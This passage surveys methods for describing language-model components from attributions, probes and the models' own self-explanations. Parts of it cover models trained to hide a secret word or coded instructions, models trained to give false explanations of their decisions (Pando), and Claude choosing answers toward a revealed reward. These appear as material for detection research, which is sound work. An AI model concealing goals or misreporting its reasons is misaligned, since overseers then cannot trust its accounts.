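### How ADAG writes and grades descriptions

ADAG averages the profiles of the neurons in each group and describes the input and output sides separately. For the input side, it marks the tokens with high attribution and passes the marked prompts to an explainer and a simulator that Choi and colleagues had fine-tuned for marked exemplars.

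For the output side, Claude Haiku 4.5 receives each prompt with its candidate next tokens and a whole-number score from −10 to 10 for each candidate. "Austin" might have a score of 10 and "Texas" a score of −2. Exemplars can't provide this evidence, because a text contains only the word that came next. To grade a description, a language model receives the same prompts and candidates without the scores and predicts the scores. In both cases, the grade is the correlation between the predicted and true scores.

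The team tested this on eight hand-made groups for the Dallas prompt, so that errors in the automatic grouping couldn't affect the result. An expert wrote descriptions from the same evidence that the language models received. These are the correlations:

| Group | Input, human | Input, language model | Output, human | Output, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| state | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
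| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| capital | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| location | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| say a location | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

On inputs, the expert and the language model did about equally well, with means of 0.779 and 0.774, though the expert did better on all three groups whose names begin with "say". On outputs, the language model did better on seven of the eight groups and tied on the other, with a mean of 0.812 against the expert's 0.648.

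The advantage on outputs is probably smaller than it looks. The language model wrote 20 descriptions of each group, and the table gives the score of the best one. If the scores followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 20 would average about 0.84, a larger gain than the gap in the table. Some of that gain is real, since a user of the system also gets the best description. The rest is luck, because the same scores are used to choose the best description and to measure its quality. Writing one description of each group and scoring it on new prompts would give a fairer comparison with the expert.

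The scores also depend on the language models that do the grading, as they did for Choi and colleagues. ADAG grades each description on prompts that the explainer has already seen, which all have the same form, so a high score is weak evidence that the description fits other texts.

The full list of 64 automatic groups suggests that a good score doesn't guarantee a readable description. The winning input description for one group begins with the non-word "mustacheardownloader", and another gives the programming term "ujson" as an example of a state. The description of the group for Dallas and Texas lists "hard drinks" as an example of a location. The simulator may have ignored these parts and relied on the general idea that cities mattered.

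*ADAG* doesn't test whether attributions are better evidence than exemplars, since neither its main experiments nor its appendices compare descriptions written from each. The closest experiment varies how many tokens the system marks for the explainer, and marking few worked best. *ADAG* instead justifies using attributions with its finding that many neurons depend on distant tokens. That is a sensible reason, but it doesn't show how much attributions improve the descriptions.

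### What happens when a group is removed

After describing each group, ADAG has Claude Opus 4.6 condense the two descriptions into a label of one to three words. A label such as "not[southern capitals]" means that the group suppresses those answers. The team then checked the labels by setting all the neurons in a group to zero. These are some of the results for the Dallas prompt:

| Group set to zero | Likeliest next tokens |
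|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5% |
| capital city first token | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| Dallas Texas | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| capital city initiation | Austin 87.9%, Texas 9.3% |
| not[southern capitals] | Austin 98.4%, Texas 1.2% |

The first two groups correspond well to the two steps researchers had found by hand. Without "capital city first token", the model still finds the state but doesn't name its capital. Without "Dallas Texas", it still tends to name a capital but has lower confidence in the state.

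The same groups had similar effects on other prompts. On the Los Angeles prompt, setting the "capital city first token" group to zero changed the top answer from "Sacramento" to "California". On a prompt about Georgia, the model tended to answer with the state instead of Atlanta. Removing a group labelled "state name bias" made Atlanta the top answer, as expected from the label.

Arora and colleagues conclude that the labels are accurate, which seems fair for these groups but is hard to judge for the others. Of the 25 groups listed for the Dallas prompt, only one changed the top answer when removed. Eleven have "not" labels, most of them about capitals or factual answers, so we might expect removing them to make Austin more likely. Austin's probability rose for five, stayed the same for three and fell slightly for three. Most of these changes were under half a percentage point, and a group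 that suppresses Austin may suppress other answers even more, so removing it could make Austin less likely.

The labels also vary between runs. One group appears in the appendices as both "western state capitals" and "Montana capitals", and another as both "Huntington state names" and "West North". The neurons were the same, so the difference comes from the last step, in which a language model shortens the descriptions.

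A label can also be too narrow. In Qwen3 32B, a larger model, setting a group labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" to zero cut the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%. The team describes the group as a broad one for capitals, which fits this result much better than the label.

The team also used ADAG to find groups of neurons that influence whether Llama gives unsafe medical advice.

### Grouping by description alone

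Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, use a much simpler method. They describe each feature in a graph and ask a language model to sort the descriptions. Their pipeline doesn't use attribution profiles.

The graphs come from transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, GPT-5 mini receives five exemplars and the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses, and it writes a short description. It has to distinguish features that represent a concept from those that prepare the model to say it, so "Texas" and "say Texas" stay apart. Then GPT-5 mini groups the features in three stages:

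1. It sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups and leaves out any that seem irrelevant.
2. It assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, mostly to existing groups.
3. It reviews the result, merges groups that mean the same thing and drops those that don't bear on the prompt.

The team tested the pipeline on 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. In two of the other three, it missed a suitable feature that was in the graph. In the third, the graph had no suitable feature to find.

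GPT-5 mini also receives the prompt and the model's three most likely answers at every stage of the grouping. It could therefore name a group "Texas" because that is the obvious step from Dallas. The instructions require names to come only from the feature descriptions, but a language model may not follow them perfectly. Interventions provide better evidence. Setting the intermediate groups to zero generally made the right answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely. This held whether or not the model had answered the prompt correctly.

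### Scores against human groupings

Patel and colleagues also compared their groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs covering topics such as grammar, currencies and sports. In feature detection, a language model reads a group's description and picks the one feature out of ten that belongs to the group. In text detection, it picks the five texts out of ten that activate the group's features.

| Grouping | Feature detection | Text detection | Features grouped per graph |
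|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 |
| Pipeline, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 |
| Pipeline, 100 most influential features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 48.5 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% | not reported |

The pipeline has an advantage over people in feature detection because it groups features by how similar their descriptions are, which is also what the test measures. People can use other evidence, such as a feature's position in the graph, so their groups may contain features with less similar descriptions.

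The score of 93.4% is probably also due to easier wrong options, which the test draws from features that belong to no group. People grouped only about 34 features per graph, so many of their wrong options were relevant features. When the pipeline processes the whole graph, the ungrouped features are mostly ones it classified as irrelevant, which are easier to rule out. The runs on 50 or 100 features are a fairer comparison with the human groups. On text detection, which depends less on the wording of feature descriptions, the human and automatic groups scored about the same.

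Annotation costs little enough to use at large scale. A heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents to annotate, and one with about 585 features costs about 60 cents. The team annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia and had a language model select ten for people to inspect. Two of the ten were interesting. In one, the model continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The text doesn't mention water, but features for rivers were already active, which suggests that the model was preparing to name a river.

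### Coherent labels that explain little

The pipeline did much worse on arithmetic. Earlier research had found that language models add two numbers along parallel paths, one of which works out the last digit exactly while the other estimates the size of the sum. Good labels should reveal steps like these. Patel and colleagues ran the pipeline on about 200 additions and had a language model classify the resulting 1,885 group names. About 65% named symbols in the text, such as a digit or a plus sign, and 29% were about producing a number. Only 12 named a step in the calculation.

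These groups still scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. A group labelled "plus sign" can be coherent without explaining how the model adds. The scores measure whether a group's members belong together, so a researcher who relied on them wouldn't notice that the explanation was missing.

ADAG's labels for arithmetic are more specific. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 in Llama and found groups with labels such as "sums near 42" and "correct even sums". The first group contributed mainly when the sum was close to 40 or 140, a pattern that a reader couldn't easily learn from web texts containing digits. ADAG probably has this advantage because it describes what a group does on the task itself, across thousands of related sums.

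But the comparison isn't controlled, because Llama is about four times the size of Gemma 2 2B and its components are neurons, while Gemma's are transcoder features. Neither zeroing nor doubling any single group of neurons changed Llama's answer to 18 + 24. The labels may describe real patterns, but this test doesn't show that any one group is necessary.

### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo also use prompts, but they give most of them to the model under study. They run each feature in a graph of Gemma 2 2B on four or five short new texts, called probes. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder and can write to the outputs of several later MLPs.

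A separate language model writes the probes, which keep the style of the original prompt but change its content. For Dallas, they include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The researchers record where each feature is most active in each probe, and fixed rules then assign it one of four roles:

| Role | Main rule | Example of a name |
|---|---|---|
| Single word | Most active on the same content word in at least 80% of probes | Texas |
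| Say X | Most active on function words such as "is" or "the", in layer 7 or later | Say (Austin) |
| Relationship | Active across much of the text, with no clear peak | (containing) related |
| Concept | Most active on several related content words | Hopper |

One feature shows why a single prompt isn't enough. In the Dallas prompt, it is active only on "is", so it looks like a feature for that word. In the probes, it is also active on "the" and "as", and it is most active just before the word "capital". Its label under the rules is therefore "Say (capital)".

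Each name comes from a word in a probe, so no language model writes it. This makes every decision easy to check and avoids the unstable wording of ADAG's labels. But the probes contain only the concepts that the language model generated, so they might not include a word for an unexpected idea that Gemma used to reach its answer. The rules also rely on a list of English function words, and they failed on a French prompt until the researchers added French ones.

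For the Dallas graph, the method placed 458 of the 1,182 features into eight groups, while a human annotation of the same prompt placed 21 features into five. The automatic groups carried 53% of the influence from the input to the output, and the human groups carried 30%. The difference mostly reflects how many features each grouping includes, because this measure doesn't depend on how the features are divided into groups.

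A better test is to swap one state for another. On a prompt about a city in a different state, the researchers suppressed the groups for that state and amplified the groups from the Dallas graph. If the labels are right, the model should answer "Austin". The swap worked for 40 of 49 states with the automatic groups and for 38 with the human ones. It worked for none with random features and for at most 6 with the most influential features in the graph.

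The difference between 40 for the automatic groups and 38 for the human groups is too small to favour either method. The human annotation covers only the Dallas graph, so the groups for the other 49 states were generated automatically in both cases. The human groups did nearly as well with only 21 features, so they may be the better explanation for a reader.

The success rates also depend on some searching. Across all 2,450 pairs of states, swapping the groups for the state and the capital was the best fixed choice and worked in 43.6% of pairs. Choosing the best combination for each pair and trying several strengths raised the rate to 72.8%. Random features succeeded in only 0.7% of pairs even with several tries, so searching alone doesn't explain the result. The same procedure worked in 77.8% of pairs for authors of books, 41.7% for founders of companies and 18.9% for first names of painters.

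By default, the amplified features were 20 times as strong as normal. A successful swap therefore shows that the features can push the model towards "Austin", but it is weaker evidence that they do so in ordinary use. Setting groups to zero, as ADAG does, comes closer to testing their ordinary role, although it can miss groups whose role other components can take over.

### What the three methods allow one to compare

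All three methods use gradients to build the graph. Patel and colleagues, like Birardi and Paulo, first use gradients to find which features matter for the prompt, then decide what those features mean without attribution scores. Their results show that prompting can replace attribution in the naming step, but not whether it can replace it in the tracing step.

| | ADAG | Patel and colleagues | Birardi and Paulo |
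|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 2B |
| Components | Neurons | Transcoder features | Cross-layer transcoder features |
| Evidence for grouping | Attribution profiles | Descriptions, mostly from exemplars | Activations on probes |
| Source of the names | Language model | Language model | Fixed rules |
| Main score | Correlation with attribution scores | Picking the right feature or texts | Successful swaps |

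The scores are on different scales, so we can't determine which method is best by comparing a correlation of 0.774, a detection rate of 81% and 40 successful swaps out of 49. Each team's comparison with people is more informative, because it uses the same model and score for both. In those comparisons, all three automatic methods did roughly as well as people, with the advantages in selection and scoring already described.

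All three also found groups for Texas and for capitals on the Dallas prompt. They reached the same steps from very different kinds of evidence, which is encouraging. But the prompt was already the best-known example in the field, and the developers knew what a good result should look like. Birardi and Paulo designed their method around that prompt. Arithmetic is a harder test of whether a method can reveal a computation that the labels don't make obvious, and only two of the teams tried it.

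In an experiment that comes closer to a direct comparison, Patel and colleagues used ADAG's code to trace neurons in Gemma on their 100 prompts about capitals, then described and grouped the neurons with their own pipeline. The pipeline placed only 21.6% of the neurons into groups, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. For a prompt about Burlington, it found a "Vermont" group among the transcoder features but not among the neurons. Exemplars therefore seem to work less well for grouping neurons, which are often polysemantic, than for grouping transcoder features.

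Attribution profiles might do better on those neurons, because they record only what a neuron does on the prompts in question. Nobody has published that comparison. It would require grouping the same traced neurons once by profile and once by description, then measuring how much the probability of the right answer falls when each version of the "Vermont" group is set to zero.

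## Asking a model to describe its own internal features

Exemplars and attribution scores both come from running the model on texts. A researcher can instead insert a component's vector into a prompt and ask the model what the vector means. This requires no such texts, so a poor choice of exemplars can't mislead the model. But the answer comes without evidence that a reader could check.

### Inserting a vector in place of a word

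Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, showed that Llama 2 70B could do this to some extent without extra training. Their method describes the running vector at one token:

1. Run the model on a text and save the running vector at one token and layer.
2. Write a second prompt that asks for a summary of a message, with a placeholder where the message should be.
3. Run the model on this prompt, and overwrite the placeholder's vector at an early layer with the saved one.
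4. Let the model write its answer as usual.

The model tends to keep writing after it has used up the information in the vector. If the answer is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the vector may have contained only "Mount Everest", and the rest may be a natural continuation. To separate the two, the team gives each word a relevancy score:

relevancy = P(word | earlier words, vector inserted) − P(word | earlier words, no vector)

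Suppose "Everest" has a probability of 0.80 with the vector and 0.01 without it. Its score is 0.79, so the vector caused the word. If "attraction" has a probability of 0.90 with the vector and 0.88 without it, its score is 0.02, and the earlier words explain it. A high score doesn't show that the word correctly describes the vector.

The team used synthetic text games as a test with known answers. They saved the vector at the last mention of an object and asked the model to choose between two possible states of that object. The model was right 60% to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and did better with vectors from later layers. A simple classifier needed about 100 labelled examples to do as well.

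### Why the scale matters

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, applied the method to SAE features. Their prompt asks for the meaning of the word "X", and they replace the vector at "X" with the feature's direction. A saved running vector already has a length, but a direction doesn't, so the researcher has to choose one:

inserted vector = scale × feature direction

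The choice of scale greatly affects the answer. At low scales, the model gave contradictory definitions. At high scales, it gave definitions so generic that they would fit almost anything, such as "X" being a term for some particular thing. Low scales probably fail because every layer adds to the running vector. If the inserted vector has a length of 1 and the next layer adds one with a length of 10, the inserted vector makes up only a small part of the sum.

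In both cases the answer still reads like a dictionary entry, but its fluency doesn't indicate whether it is accurate. The prompt asks for a definition, and a language model can write one even when it can't interpret the vector.

The team used two signs to judge whether a scale was working. One was the similarity between the feature's direction and the running vector at the end of the prompt, which suggests that the information has reached that point. The other was how uncertain the model was about the first word of its answer. Neither was reliable alone, but a weighted combination more often ranked the best scale in the top three.

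They then compared the answers with Neuronpedia's exemplar-based labels for features in one layer of Gemma 2B. A language model judged that the two agreed about 51% of the time when it could consider explanations at all 32 scales, and 54% when it could consider only the three scales that the combined measure ranked highest. The team read 100 of the disagreements themselves. By a forgiving standard, only the model's own explanation was right in 33 cases and only the exemplar label in 9. By a stricter standard, the counts were 20 and 21. Neuronpedia's labels were a weak baseline because GPT-3.5 had written each one from a few exemplars.

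The two standards differ mainly in whether a definition counts when the feature responds to a particular word. For example, one feature is most active on the word "compile". Its exemplar label named the word, while the model explained the word's broader meaning. Definitions are even less informative for features that depend on spelling. For a feature active on words beginning with "Char", the answers included definitions that fit "charity" and "charming", which didn't reveal the pattern. Asking the model to repeat "X" four times instead of defining it helped somewhat.

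The imaginary "capital" component could have a similar problem. The inserted direction is what an SAE feature adds to the rebuilt vector, but a separate set of weights determines when the feature is active. The model might therefore correctly answer "a seat of government" without mentioning the condition about states.

### Training a model on known answers

Li and colleagues got better results by training explainers on Neuronpedia's labels, mainly for SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B. If the explainer's vectors have a different number of dimensions from the target's, training also involves learning a matrix that converts one to the other.

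They tested the explainers on 1,550 held-out features. GPT-4.1 mini judged how closely each description matched the Neuronpedia label, and a simulator predicted activations from the description. The last column shows how well the explainers described whole running vectors, which they had not trained on. All scores are out of 100:

| Explainer | Judge | Simulation, SAE features | Simulation, running vectors |
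|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the target model | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, conversion trained beforehand | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, conversion started at random | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
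| SelfIE, best of five scales | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| Neuronpedia labels | 100 | 43.3 | not available |

Training clearly helps, but the size of the improvement depends on the scoring method. The trained target model leads SelfIE by 36 points under the judge and by about 9 in simulation. The judge's scores are based on agreement with Neuronpedia, whose style the explainer has learned, so the smaller gap is probably closer to the real improvement, though the simulator was also trained on Neuronpedia labels. SelfIE also beats the nearest-neighbour method in both simulation columns, although it scores far lower under the judge.

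In early experiments, the explainers did poorly at reproducing descriptions of features from outside the residual stream, so these results may not extend to neurons.

### Errors in the training labels

The training labels come from exemplars, so they can be wrong in the same ways as other exemplar-based descriptions. The team read 100 of the trained explainer's answers that the judge had scored at zero and found that poor labels caused about 44% of these failures, while the explainer was clearly at fault in only about 27%. For example, Neuronpedia described one feature as technical terms about computation, but the explainer described it as active on phrases indicating comparison or contrast, which fits texts containing "rather than" and "not".

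The explainer can improve on its training labels because many of their errors follow no pattern it could learn. But it can learn systematic errors. If exemplars regularly fail to show a distant cause, such as a state's name three sentences earlier, the labels will regularly omit it. The explainer would then learn to omit it too, and the judge would mark the incomplete explanation as correct.

### Does a model explain itself best?

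The table suggests that close relatives of the target model, whose internal vectors resemble its own, can explain its features about as well as it can. This differs slightly from Li and colleagues' conclusion that models explain their own features better than other models do. Llama 3 8B does as well as the target, and the chat version does about as well when scored by the judge. Training the conversion matrix beforehand on matching text raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score from 63.9 to 74.1, and its simulation score for SAE features then matched the target's.

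When the target was Gemma 2 9B, its chat version scored 57.1 under the judge, Gemma 2 9B itself scored 43.5, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.5. Having vectors similar to the target's therefore seems to matter more than being the same model, which fits the view that an unrelated model mainly lacks a way to translate the target's vectors into its own.

The advantage is still useful. With only 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% and 80% of its final scores on the two measures for held-out SAE features, compared with 35% and 24% for Qwen. A team with few good labels would benefit from starting with the target model or a closely related one.

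### Predicting measured effects

The training answers for the other two tasks don't depend on anyone's description. The first task uses activation patching. For example, the researchers replaced activations at one token of "Paris is the capital of" with those from a sentence about Rome, and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. The explainer receives the original text, the token, the layers and the inserted vector, and predicts the result. In the second task, the target model answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint, and the explainer predicts what the target model would answer if the hint were removed.

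These are the percentages of predictions that were entirely correct:

| Target | Explainer | Activation patching | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B, never given the vector | 59.9 | not applicable |
| Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, never given the vector | 45.2 | not applicable |
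| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | 41.7 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 3.2 | 8.1 |

Each model predicts its own behaviour best, and here the correct answers are measured. But withholding the vector lowers the explainer's score on patching by only three or four points, and Qwen without the vector still predicts its own results better than Llama does with it. The explainer must therefore rely mostly on the text, the token and the layers. A copy of Qwen can presumably work out what Qwen would normally answer, and it can learn from training which replacements tend to matter.

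The hint task involves no vector. The explainer reads the question as ordinary text and could do well by answering it while ignoring the hint. This ability is useful, and untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, although roughly half the answers changed by design. But it is knowledge of the model's behaviour, which is little evidence of whether the model can read its own components. Both tasks also concern one change to one text, so a correct prediction isn't a general description of a component.

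### Successors that answer questions

*Activation oracles* answer any question about a vector instead of only defining it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained them on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predictions of the words before or after a passage. To avoid choosing a scale for each source, they add the vector to the placeholder's own vector *h* after matching their lengths:

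new vector = h + (length of h) × v / (length of v)

If *h* has a length of 50, the added vector also has a length of 50, whatever the original length of *v*.

The main tests use models with a secret that the researchers know. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to hint at a word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. Versions of Llama 3.3 70B followed coded instructions that they would not reveal, and there the oracle succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. The oracle is often wrong, and because it never learned to express doubt, its wrong answers can sound as certain as its right ones.

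The experiment most directly relevant to components is in an appendix. The team added about 45,000 SAE features, with descriptions, to the oracle's training data. The oracle became much better at describing features but did not outperform GPT-5 mini working from exemplars, and its results on the secret-keeping tests barely changed. The team left the feature data out of the final version.

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to make the answers traceable. An encoder reduces each running vector in Llama 3.1 8B to 16 active concepts out of 32,768. A second model, the decoder, receives only those concepts and a question, so a researcher can look up which concepts it received for any answer. The encoder and decoder learn together by predicting the text that follows a passage. In one case, Llama refused a harmful request and cited the user's safety, while the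 decoder attributed the refusal to legal liability. Concepts related to liability were active.

The descriptions of these concepts still come from exemplars. For a question on whether the model assumed that a user was male, the relevant concepts had descriptions such as the token "Jeff" and the name "Luis". A reader can understand how these relate to the question but has to infer the connection. In simulation, the concepts scored better than SAE features when both had fewer than 36 million tokens of training data. With more data, SAEs that allowed 50 active features scored better than the concepts.

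### SAEVerbalizer

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) returned to single SAE features with a larger model, Gemma 3 27B. They filtered Neuronpedia's labels for quality, trained the model on 48,000 of them and measured how often its descriptions agreed with held-out labels. Agreement was 52.3% on features that met the training standard and 56.1% on features that met a stricter one. It reached 80.5% on a smaller set from the start of the SAE's list, where the SAE's training method tends to put the most important features. Without this training, the model's agreement was between 1.2% and 2.5%.

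That is far below the 51% that Kharlapenko and colleagues found for an untrained model, but they gave the judge explanations at 32 scales and dropped features with weak signals. Here the scale hardly mattered once the model had trained with it. Adding the direction at 10% of the surrounding vectors' length gave 50.6% agreement on the first set, compared with 52.7% at 100%. Agreement fell to 18.9% only when the signal was very weak, at 1%.

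The trained model can also name spelling patterns. It described one feature as "gu- prefix". The untrained model had missed this sort of pattern with "Char". When the researchers inserted the directions for love and coffee together, the trained model answered "love of coffee".

However, the agreement scores compare one description with another, so a description that correctly added a condition missing from the exemplar label could count as a disagreement. The filtering also removed features whose exemplars had no coherent pattern, where an alternative to exemplars would be most useful.

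### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's method needs no correct labels for its main stage of training. The *natural language autoencoders* page explains that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check an explanation of it directly. The method instead tests whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the explanation.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call the two models the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The verbalizer turns a running vector *h* into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector ĥ. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when ĥ is close to *h*. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

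FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from h to ĥ) / (average squared distance from h to the mean vector)

If these distances are 0.3 and 1.0, the FVE is 0.7. An untrained copy of the model wrote nonsense, so the team first trained the verbalizer on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be tracking at a given point in a text. This gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to 0.6–0.8.

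An explanation can produce a good reconstruction and still contain false claims. The explanations often invent details, such as a historical source that the text never mentions. As the FVE rose, the rate of false claims stayed about the same. Broad themes were more accurate than specifics, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average.

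The team compared some explanations with attribution. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 received a sum whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492, and the model reported 491. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance. An attribution graph supported this: features for "ends with 91" were active across the original problem, and the early answer had a stronger influence than the tool's result.

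They also tested explanations by intervention. Before the second line of a rhyming couplet, an explanation mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit-related words with mouse-related ones, passed both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference:

steering vector = ĥ from the edited text − ĥ from the original text

This worked about half the time, but it is weak evidence of a plan because a vector built from text about mice might simply promote the word "mouse". A second experiment avoided that problem by using an edit that didn't specify an answer. The prompt asked for an odd number but also revealed a reward for even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation produced a steering vector that made odd answers much more common. The behaviour was sensitive to small details of the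 prompt, so the example may not generalise.

### Which descriptions had an independent check

| Work | What the model describes | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Running vectors | Known states in text games |
| Kharlapenko and colleagues | SAE features | Exemplar labels and human judgement |
| Li and colleagues, descriptions | SAE features | Exemplar labels and simulation |
| Li and colleagues, other tasks | Results of interventions | Measured results |
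| Karvonen and colleagues | Running vectors | Secrets trained into models |
| Huang and colleagues | Running vectors, through concepts | Simulation and the model's behaviour |
| Meng and colleagues | SAE features | Exemplar labels |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Running vectors | Reconstruction, attribution graphs and steering |

The checks against attribution and steering all concern running vectors, which mix many features at one token of one text. The checks on single SAE features use exemplar labels, activations or human judgement. None of these teams compared the model's own description of a feature with that feature's input attributions.

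An informal experiment from 2026 used Anthropic's method to label features, in an attempt to connect the two lines of work. For each of 40 SAE features of Gemma 3 27B, its author collected the five texts that activated the feature most strongly and produced two labels. One came from the texts in the usual way. For the other, a verbalizer explained the running vector at each text's most active token, and a language model wrote a label from the five explanations. Both sets of labels scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing, so the experiment can't show which source of evidence is better.

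Exemplar labels have done much better on these tests elsewhere, which suggests a problem with the setup. The author suspects the problem is how the texts were divided, because the labels were based on the top five texts and scored on the next ten. One feature's three strongest texts were about selling through the website Redbubble, but lower-ranked ones included release notes for a software fix and an article about an Indian bandit. The exemplar label mentioned Redbubble and the other label mentioned online selling in general, so neither fitted these lower-ranked texts.

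## Recovering a hidden rule from gradients or from the model's own account

Attribution and self-explanation are easier to compare when researchers already know the right answer. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained a hidden decision rule into each of 720 small language models and measured which kinds of evidence helped another model recover it. The benchmark concerns a whole model's decisions rather than the role of a single component, but two of its tools supply written descriptions of SAE or transcoder features. The results therefore show whether such descriptions help predict what a model will do.

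### How the benchmark works

All 720 models are fine-tuned copies of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Each outputs "yes" or "no" in one of three scenarios: buying a car, choosing a film or judging whether a request violates a policy. Every input has ten named fields. Five hold numbers, such as a car's price, and five have two possible values, such as new or used. The hidden rule is a randomly generated decision tree that tests between one and four of the fields. For example, one path in a tree that tests three fields might lead to "yes" when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

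The team trained the models to explain themselves in three different ways:

- With truthful explanations, the model gives its answer and then the fields and values that led to it.
- With no explanations, the model learns only to answer yes or no.
- With false explanations, the model gives the right answer and then a reason from a second tree that uses entirely different fields. In the example above, it might cite an unauthorised user, a complex request and a low trust score.

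There are 20 models for each combination of scenario, number of fields and kind of explanation. The team kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of held-out inputs.

The test has three steps:

1. GPT-5.1 receives ten inputs with the model's answers, plus one tool's output for the same ten inputs.
2. It writes down the rule it thinks the model follows.
3. GPT-4.1 applies that written rule to 90 other inputs, and the accuracy is the share of its predictions that match the model's answers.

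The baseline omits the tool. To get the model's own explanation, the researchers begin its reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and record the next ten tokens.

The plain gradient tool gives each field a score:

field score = sum over the field's tokens of the length of ∂(logit of "yes" − logit of "no")/∂(token embedding)

This is sensitivity, the simplest gradient measure, which does not multiply the gradient by the input. The RelP tool uses the altered backward pass instead, and it also sums absolute values. Both tools therefore show which fields mattered, but not whether a field pushed the answer towards "yes" or "no".

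### Which evidence helped

Each cell gives the accuracy first and a field score second, both in percent. The field score measures whether the written rule names the right fields, and each setting averages 240 models:

| Evidence added to the ten examples | Truthful explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 79.4 / 75.7 | 79.7 / 78.4 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| Plain gradient | 75.8 / 71.4 | 77.9 / 73.6 | 77.6 / 73.7 |
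| The model's explanation | 81.8 / 80.5 | 76.4 / 65.7 | 73.1 / 56.2 |
| Labels of SAE features, chosen by gradient | 72.0 / 58.2 | 74.9 / 63.2 | 74.9 / 64.7 |
| Attribution graph of transcoder features | 70.7 / 57.0 | 73.3 / 60.2 | 75.5 / 65.6 |
| None (baseline) | 73.0 / 60.1 | 75.0 / 61.6 | 75.0 / 64.2 |

When the models had learned to explain themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. It beat RelP by only 2.4 points, with 90% confidence intervals of about two points either way. The test may understate how much a truthful model can tell us, because ten tokens are too few to name three or four fields with their values.

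False explanations lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points compared with having no tool. GPT-5.1 could check each explanation against the ten examples, which probably limited the drop. It was still somewhat misled, since its rules mentioned the false fields 21.8% of the time, compared with 15.2% expected by chance. RelP's accuracy was nearly the same in all three settings, as expected for a method that doesn't use the model's explanation.

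RelP's advantage looks very different depending on the measure. Without explanations, it beat the baseline by 16.8 points in naming the right fields but by only 4.7 points in accuracy. The field score combines precision (the share of named fields that matter) with recall (the share of relevant fields that the rule names):

field score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one case, the real rule used a car's colour, horsepower and drivetrain, and GPT-5.1 wrote that the model outputs yes for white cars with front-wheel drive. Both fields it named were correct, but it missed horsepower, so the precision was 1, the recall was 2/3 and the field score was 0.8. GPT-5.1's rule predicted 75% of the held-out answers.

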